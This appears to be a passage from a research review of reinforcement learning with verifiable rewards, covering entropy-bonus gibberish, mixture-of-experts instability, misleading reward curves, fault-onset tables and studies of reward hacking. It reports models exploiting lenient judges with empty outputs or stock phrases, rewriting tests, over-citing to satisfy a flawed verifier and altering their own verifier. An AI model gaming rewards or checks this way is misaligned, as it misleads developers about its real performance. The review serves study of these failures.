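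Training accuracy on the problem reached nearly 100% before step 100, but the average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. In a second run, on a geometry problem, the average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. That run ended at 35.7%, almost the same as the 35.9% from training on 1,209 problems.

After about 1,400 steps on the first problem and 1,800 on the second, the model's answers to its training problem began mixing the correct calculation with long, meaningless text in several languages. Its answers to test problems remained readable, and it still solved 74% of MATH-500 at step 1,860.

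The entropy bonus probably explains much of this. If the model solves the problem 99% of the time, only about 10 of the 128 groups in a step contain a wrong answer and so produce an update from the reward, but the entropy bonus still acts on every token. It makes the text more random, and the verifier still accepts the response as long as the final answer is 12.8. The gibberish would then be an artefact of the loss, since it earns no extra reward.

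The ablations support this interpretation. Without the entropy bonus, test scores improved little after about step 150. Wang and colleagues also removed the reward and trained with only the bonus, which raised the MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 63.4%. The bonus alone can hardly teach mathematics, so much of the gain must have come from correcting faulty output patterns. One of the untrained model's responses, for example, repeated the word "Highlight" and never gave an answer. Wang and colleagues say better formatting may account for most of the improvement from some of their training problems and a similarly large part of the improvement from the full set.

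When the model was trained on the 1,209 problems, by contrast, its training accuracy was still rising after 2,000 steps, but its test scores had not improved significantly since step 1,000 and had begun to fall.

### Instability in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, which reduces the computation needed to run a large model. Several teams have found that such models become unstable during RLVR. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, trace part of the problem to the loss giving some tokens too much or too little weight, a fault that occurs even with a perfect verifier.

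Most projects use one program to sample responses and another to train on them. The two hold the same model weights, but they do the arithmetic differently, and the sampling program often uses lower precision to save time. They therefore assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. For each token, Dong and colleagues calculate

$$\rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{infer}}}$$

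where the numerator is the training program's probability and the denominator is the sampling program's. If the programs agreed exactly, *ρ* would always be 1. The standard deviation of *ρ* over all the tokens in a step measures the mismatch. The trainer copies the latest weights to the sampling program at every step, so the mismatch ought to stay about the same. In mixture-of-experts models it keeps growing.

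A mismatch changes how much each token counts. If the training program gives a token a probability of 0.10 and the sampling program gives it 0.11, the token appears 10% more often than the loss assumes and has 10% too much influence on the update. Let *X* be the token's term in GRPO's objective, *J*. The objective that the trainer actually maximises is then approximately

$$J'=J+\sum\mathrm{Cov}\big(X,\,1/\rho\big)$$

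The average of 1/*ρ* is 1, so mismatches unrelated to the advantages cancel out and only the covariance remains. It is positive when the sampling program overestimates the probability of tokens in good responses, or underestimates it in bad ones. The update then favours some tokens for a reason unrelated to whether the answer was right.

Dong and colleagues argue that this bias pushes the model in a consistent direction and widens the mismatch, which strengthens the bias. Rare tokens make the problem worse because their mismatch varies the most. The sampling program is also more likely to pick a rare token when it overestimates that token's probability, so the trainer receives a skewed selection of rare tokens.

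The formula shows that the objective is distorted, but the claim that the mismatch grows depends on the experiments. *ρ* is fixed during each update, so the update can't increase the extra term by changing *ρ* directly.

Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on DAPO's mathematics questions, with 16 answers to each of 128 questions and four updates per step. They changed the weights in several ways. Some runs used group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), which calculates one probability ratio for the whole response and clips the response as a unit. GRPO clips each token separately, so it removes some tokens from the update and keeps others.

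| Method | Change to token weights | Growth of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Multiplied by *ρ*, up to a cap, to correct the bias | Much slower |
| GRPO | Upper clip tightened from 0.28 to 0.24 to 0.2 | Faster with each step |
| GSPO | None | No abnormal growth |
| GSPO | Tokens with a probability below 0.1 counted 1.2, 2 or 3 times | Growth returned, faster with larger weights |
| GSPO | Tokens with a probability below 0.1 ignored | Growth returned |
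| GSPO | Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 | No abnormal growth |

In the last row, multiplying the weight of rare tokens by 1.2 made the mismatch grow, but random changes of a similar size did not. A consistent bias causes the damage, because random errors average out over many updates.

The clipping result is more surprising, since clipping is meant to keep training stable. Even in the run with the tightest clip, only about 0.35% of tokens were clipped at step 400, but a small share can still matter if the selection isn't random. Clip-higher, which many projects adopted to slow entropy collapse, seems to reduce this problem too.

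When the researchers added the bias to GSPO, the model's accuracy fell and never recovered. They also report that going back to an earlier checkpoint or changing the data doesn't prevent such a collapse. In NVIDIA's run, by contrast, a hard reset was enough for progress to resume.

Dong and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Its mismatch grew by about 2%, from 0.01059 to 0.01081, while the mixture-of-experts model's grew by 88%, from 0.01418 to 0.02664, over the same number of gradient updates. They suggest that the sampling and training programs sometimes send the same token to different experts, which can turn a small numerical difference into a large one. NVIDIA's 1.5B model was also dense, so this mechanism is unlikely to have caused its Codeforces drop.

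These experiments are good evidence that biased weights increase the mismatch. They are weaker evidence that the mismatch then reduces accuracy, because giving rare tokens the wrong weight could damage the model directly. Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that the data, the hardware and the sampling software can cause other kinds of instability. The mismatch is still worth monitoring because in their runs it rose noticeably before entropy or gradient size looked abnormal. Verma also recommends switching to ratios for whole responses when training mixture-of-experts models.

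Dong and colleagues call the mechanism "objective-level hacking". It is an artefact of the loss, not a reward exploit, because no response earns undeserved reward. The objective they treat as correct also divides each response's loss by its length, so it has the length bias that Liu and colleagues found in GRPO.

Skywork uses "reward hacking" just as loosely for an effect of Adv-Mask-Before, the truncation mask described earlier. Under this mask, overall training accuracy fell, truncation became steadily more common, and accuracy with a 32K limit didn't improve. Truncated answers still received no reward, but the mask kept them from receiving the negative advantage given to finished wrong answers. On a question the model couldn't solve, it was therefore penalized less for running past the limit than for finishing with a wrong answer.

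### Reward curves that hide a decline

The DAPO team had already noted that the final training reward often had little relation to validation accuracy, and the longer runs give more extreme examples, in which the training reward would not have shown when to stop. In Wang and colleagues' run on a single problem, test scores improved for more than a thousand steps after the training reward reached its maximum. In Verma's run, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

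*Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a model for reasoning about images and text, reports that after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples, models often earned high rewards on familiar training and validation questions. The team judged that in most cases the models were repeating patterns they already knew. It chose its final checkpoint using the entropy of certain critical tokens, which correlated strongly with reasoning performance on the validation set. This signal still needs testing against accuracy on unfamiliar questions, since entropy can also rise when a model begins to produce nonsense.

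Frequent accuracy tests are a more direct safeguard, provided they contain enough questions. Verma's results ranked differently when he expanded his test from 36 questions to 500. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 questions and 2 with 500. A sudden fall on a small validation set may therefore be noise, and a team that resets its run after every such fall could credit the reset with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

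## When in training did each fault appear, and can the runs be compared?

The reports date faults by training step, GPU-hours or run number, and many give no date. The definition of a step often differs between projects, so step 250 in one may come later in training than step 400 in another.

### What one step contains

The DAPO team and NVIDIA's team used the same training library, verl, and published their settings. These are the figures from *DAPO* and *Scaling Up RL*, with some conversions that follow from them:

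| | DAPO | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per rollout step | 512 | 256 |
| Responses per question | 16 | 16 |
| Responses per rollout step | 8,192 | 4,096 |
| Gradient updates per rollout step | 16 | 4 |
| Responses per gradient update | 512 | 1,024 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000002 |
| Rollout steps in 1,000 updates | 62.5 | 250 |
| Responses used in 1,000 updates | 512,000 | 1,024,000 |

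By rollout step 1,000, DAPO's model would have had 16,000 gradient updates and NVIDIA's 4,000, but each NVIDIA update used twice as many responses. Each NVIDIA update also probably moved the model further, because NVIDIA used a higher learning rate and both teams used AdamW, whose step size depends mainly on the learning rate.

The settings are also easy to misread. DAPO's "mini-batch size" of 512 counts responses, while NVIDIA's 64 counts questions. *DAPO* plots its main result against gradient updates but gives the learning-rate warm-up as 20 rollout steps, which equal 320 gradient updates. In NVIDIA's runs 6 and 7, which used 32 responses per question, each rollout step covered twice as many responses as in the earlier runs.

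*Scaling Up RL* also mentions stable training over "hundreds of thousands of steps" without saying what counts as a step. If it meant 200,000 rollout steps, the model would have written about 819 million responses. The whole project used about 57.6 million GPU-seconds, which leaves 0.07 GPU-seconds to sample and train on each response. The steps are more likely gradient updates, though 200,000 of those would still leave only 0.28 GPU-seconds per response, and responses can run to thousands of tokens.

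### Total compute

Measuring training in GPU-hours avoids the ambiguity about steps. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero was trained on 512 GPUs for 198 hours. Liu and colleagues trained their 7B model with Dr. GRPO on eight GPUs for 27 hours.

| Run | Model size | Arithmetic | GPU-hours | GPU-hours per billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 685B | 512 × 198 | 101,376 | 148 |
| NVIDIA's eight runs | 1.5B | 32 × about 500 | About 16,000 | About 10,700 |
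| Dr. GRPO recipe | 7B | 8 × 27 | 216 | 31 |

R1-Zero used about six times as much compute as NVIDIA's project, which used about 74 times as much as the Dr. GRPO recipe. Relative to model size, though, NVIDIA's small model had by far the most training. The real gap is smaller than the one in the last column, because DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. Still, NVIDIA may have trained its model past the point where DeepSeek stopped, so faults that appeared late in NVIDIA's project may never have appeared in R1-Zero.

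GPU-hours aren't directly comparable either, because NVIDIA used H100s and Liu and colleagues used older A100s, and a longer token limit increases the GPU-hours per step without adding any updates. They also can't be used to date NVIDIA's faults, because *Scaling Up RL* doesn't give the lengths of its eight runs. If the runs were equally long, run 3 would have started after about 4,000 GPU-hours.

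### Reported onsets

In the table below, "measured" means the report gives the point at which a logged quantity changed, "figure" means it plots the change without giving a number, and "described" means it only mentions the change. Reward exploits come first, followed by all other faults. An empty cell means the reports give no information.

| Fault | Project | Model size | First reported onset | Unit | Basis | Fix |
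|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format shortcuts | Xie and colleagues | 7B | | | Described | Stricter tag rules |
| Repetition under a length reward | Yeo and colleagues | 8B | | | Described | Repetition penalty |
| Longer answers without longer thinking | Zeng and colleagues at Tencent | 8B, 14B | | | Described | Length penalties |
| Gibberish accepted by a fine-tuned checker | Huang and colleagues | 7B | About 450 | Iterations | Measured | Another type of checker |
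| Stock phrases accepted by a judge | Zhao and colleagues | | | | Described | Retrained judge |
| Empty outputs accepted by a judge | *AdvJudge-Zero* | | Within about 170 | Steps | Measured | Retrained judge |
| Memorised test outputs | DeepCoder | 14B | | | Described | At least five tests per problem |
| Rewritten tests | Khalifa and colleagues | 7B, 8B | Within 100 | Steps | Measured | Filtered fine-tuning data |
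| Lists of labels in place of a rule | Helff and colleagues | 7B | About 250 | Steps | Measured | Strict checker |
| Code in text fields | Froger and colleagues | | | | Described | Style check |
| Growing length of wrong answers | Liu and colleagues | 1.5B | When reward gains slowed | | Figure | Constant denominator |
| Truncated answers marked wrong | Skywork-OR1 | 7B | From the start | | Measured | Masking |
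| Instability as truncation rose | Khatri and colleagues | 8B | About 3,500 | GPU-hours | Measured | Interrupting long answers |
| Collapse under a format penalty | SimpleRL-Zoo | 8B | Early | | Figure | Reward for correctness only |
| Entropy collapse | Cui and colleagues | 0.5B to 32B | From the start | Gradient updates | Measured | Clip-Cov or KL-Cov |
| Entropy collapse | *DAPO* | 32B | | | Figure | Clip-higher |
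| Entropy collapse | Verma | 4B | Within 250 | Steps | Measured | Clip-Cov with clip-higher |
| Near-total failure under Clip-Cov | *Not All Entropy Is Equal* | 7B | 3,600 to 4,000 | Steps | Measured | |
| Fall back to the starting score | Skywork-OR1 | 32B | After 300 | Steps | Measured | More varied questions |
| Drop in coding score | *Scaling Up RL* | 1.5B | When run 1 was extended | Run | Figure | Hard reset |
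| Responses that didn't end | *Scaling Up RL* | 1.5B | Run 3 | Run | Figure | Penalty for not ending |
| Mismatch between sampling and training software | Dong and colleagues | 30B | Before entropy looked abnormal | | Described | Corrected token weights |
| Gibberish on the one training problem | Wang and colleagues | 1.5B | About 1,400 and 1,800 | Steps | Measured | |

Only nine of the 23 entries have a number, and these are in three different units. The figures for *AdvJudge-Zero* and for Khalifa and colleagues come from Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed both studies.

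The four numbered reward exploits all began within about the first 450 steps. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge. The policy exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. It took longest to exploit the ones least connected to the task. Exploits seem to appear early when they appear at all, but many of these runs were too short to show late exploits. Helff and colleagues, for example, stopped at about step 500.

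### Direct measurements of growing exploitation

Some studies tracked exploitation throughout training, which is more informative than recording only when it began. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. The rewards were based on rubrics, which list the criteria for a good answer to each question, and a language model judged which criteria each response met. The team first used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, then repeated the training with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

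Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria that the judge had just started to credit and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that three stronger models all rejected. With the weak judge, this share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The medical runs with 14B and 32B policies also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

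These runs have no clear onset, because well over a third of the new credits were already wrong at the first measurement. The measure is a share of new credits only, so it can rise without any increase in wrong credits. For example, if 390 of 1,000 new credits are wrong at first, and later 390 of 600 are wrong because the policy has fewer real improvements left to make, the share rises from 39% to 65%. But performance did suffer on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other policy kept improving.

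The training reward did not show this peak, since it reached its maximum at or just before the final checkpoint in every run. Mahmoud and colleagues found a better indicator. They sampled responses with the rubric in the prompt, then measured how much less likely the same responses were under the policy without it. For the three stronger models, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak.

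*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) needed no outside judges because it used a task whose true reward could be computed exactly. A 4B model explained why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request, and cited the features of the request that mattered. The program had only 124,416 possible inputs, so the team could work out which features really determined each decision.

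One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so a model could satisfy it by citing nearly everything. Within the first 50 steps, the number of cited features rose above that in the other runs. After 150 steps, the verifier's score on held-out tests was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Response length looked normal throughout, so monitoring length alone would have missed the exploit.

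In ten further runs with other models and settings, the flawed verifier always led to a lower true score than exact rewards did, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The loss was smaller than in the original setting, at 0.017 to 0.096 compared with 0.218. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it.

### Shapes of the reward curves

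Gupta and Joshi sort the curves in their 58 studies partly by how the true reward changes while the training reward rises. In a plateau, the true reward stalls, as in Helff and colleagues' run with the loose checker. In a divergence, it falls. For example, when one team used a model that grades reasoning steps as the reward for final answers, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. A rebound can occur when the policy can change its own verifier. Early attempts to cheat fail, the policy goes back to honest answers, and later attempts succeed. One such run ended with Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, cheating in 99.9% of its responses and solving 1.2% of problems.

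The shape of a fault's curve affects what "onset" can mean. A divergence has a visible turning point, but a plateau looks like ordinary slowing unless the team knows how far training would have got without cheating. In a rebound, cheating starts twice, and a team that stopped training between the two starts would report that its model had resisted cheating.

The same loophole can also affect true reward differently over the course of training. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, true reward collapsed in the models that inherited cheating from their fine-tuning data, but only levelled off in those that found the loophole through reinforcement learning alone.

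### When wrong answers spread or die out

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a condition for reward to rise while accuracy falls. Let *p* be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and *q* the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, accuracy is *p*(1 − *q*), and it falls whenever

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

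If the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 60% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 40% to 50%, accuracy stays at 30%. If that share rises faster, accuracy falls even though the reward keeps improving.

In a small simulation, accuracy depended heavily on *q*, the share of wrong answers, at the start. Accuracy improved when *q* started at 0.1, improved and then declined when it started at 0.3, and declined throughout when it started at 0.5. The team also fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture containing 30% hacked responses, then trained it with reinforcement learning on a task in which the verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. The prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were right. The 30% share is far higher than the 1.2% of bad examples in Khalifa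 and colleagues' data, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for its speed.

Moya and colleagues also proved that nobody can detect such errors in general from the training record alone, even a complete one. The prompts, responses and rewards would look the same if every accepted answer were right. Dating the start of a reward exploit therefore requires an outside check, such as a stricter checker or a stronger judge.

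Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied a different condition, the number of questions on which the verifier accepts the same wrong answer. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems and calculated its full distribution of answers at every step. Their verifier accepted one wrong answer to each problem, and these wrong answers initially made up 12.8% of accepted answers. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, the share fell to 2.5% and final accuracy was 97.4%. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all the problems, the share ended at 16.0% on average and final accuracy was 84.0%.

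The difference arises because the model uses the same weights for every problem. Training on a problem where the wrong answer passes makes that answer more likely on all problems, and training on one where it fails makes it less likely. In the simplest version of the theory, the answer spreads while the share of problems where it passes exceeds the model's current pass rate. If it passes on 60% of problems, it would spread while the pass rate is 40% and start to decline once the pass rate goes above 60%. An exploit could therefore grow early and fade later without any fix.

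This prediction rests on simplifying assumptions that the team's model violates, and the outcome also depended on the learning rate. With the same wrong answer accepted everywhere, the final share ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs, and the median was below the starting share. At three times the learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

The broad pattern does fit the larger experiments. Empty responses, which an overly lenient judge accepts on almost any question, spread quickly. The errors caused by MBPP's weak tests vary from program to program, and they did not spread.

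### Distortions in the published record

Short runs make faults look rarer and earlier than they are. Suppose a fault has a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting at each step, so it starts after 1,000 steps on average. Only 39% of 500-step runs would show it, and in those runs it would start after about 229 steps on average. The numbers in the onset table are close to this, so we can't tell from the table whether a fault tends to start early or the runs were too short to show later starts.

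Teams also change their recipe once something breaks. Every later fault in NVIDIA's project appeared in a model that had already gone through a reset, new data or a new penalty, so the order of the faults may not apply to other teams' runs. Most reports don't include a run like NVIDIA's extension of run 1, which kept the recipe unchanged.

Unpublished failed runs are harder to account for. The collapse of five out of ten identical runs in *AdvJudge-Zero* suggests that they matter. At that rate, a team that trained once would have an even chance of seeing no collapse, and a team that trained three times would have a one-in-eight chance. Gupta and Joshi note that several central results in their review rest on a single run. Their collection is also biased in the other direction, toward failures, because researchers who study verifier errors choose settings where errors are likely. The two biases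 don't cancel out, and neither kind of study gives a usable estimate of how often an ordinary run fails.

The choice of models limits the evidence most clearly. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and few train anything larger than 32B. A faulty reward can also go unnoticed with Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, whereas Llama-3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8%. A team relying on this benchmark could see scores rise for hundreds of steps under a broken verifier and date the fault much too late.

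Model size may matter less, at least within the range these projects cover. Mahmoud and colleagues found nearly the same growth in wrong credits at 7B, 14B and 32B. Ability may matter more than size, and a model that seems resistant to an exploit may be too weak to use it. When Arunkumar and colleagues gave Phi-3.5-mini, another small Microsoft model, more fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, its loss of true score under the flawed verifier grew from a negligible 0.017 to 0.087.
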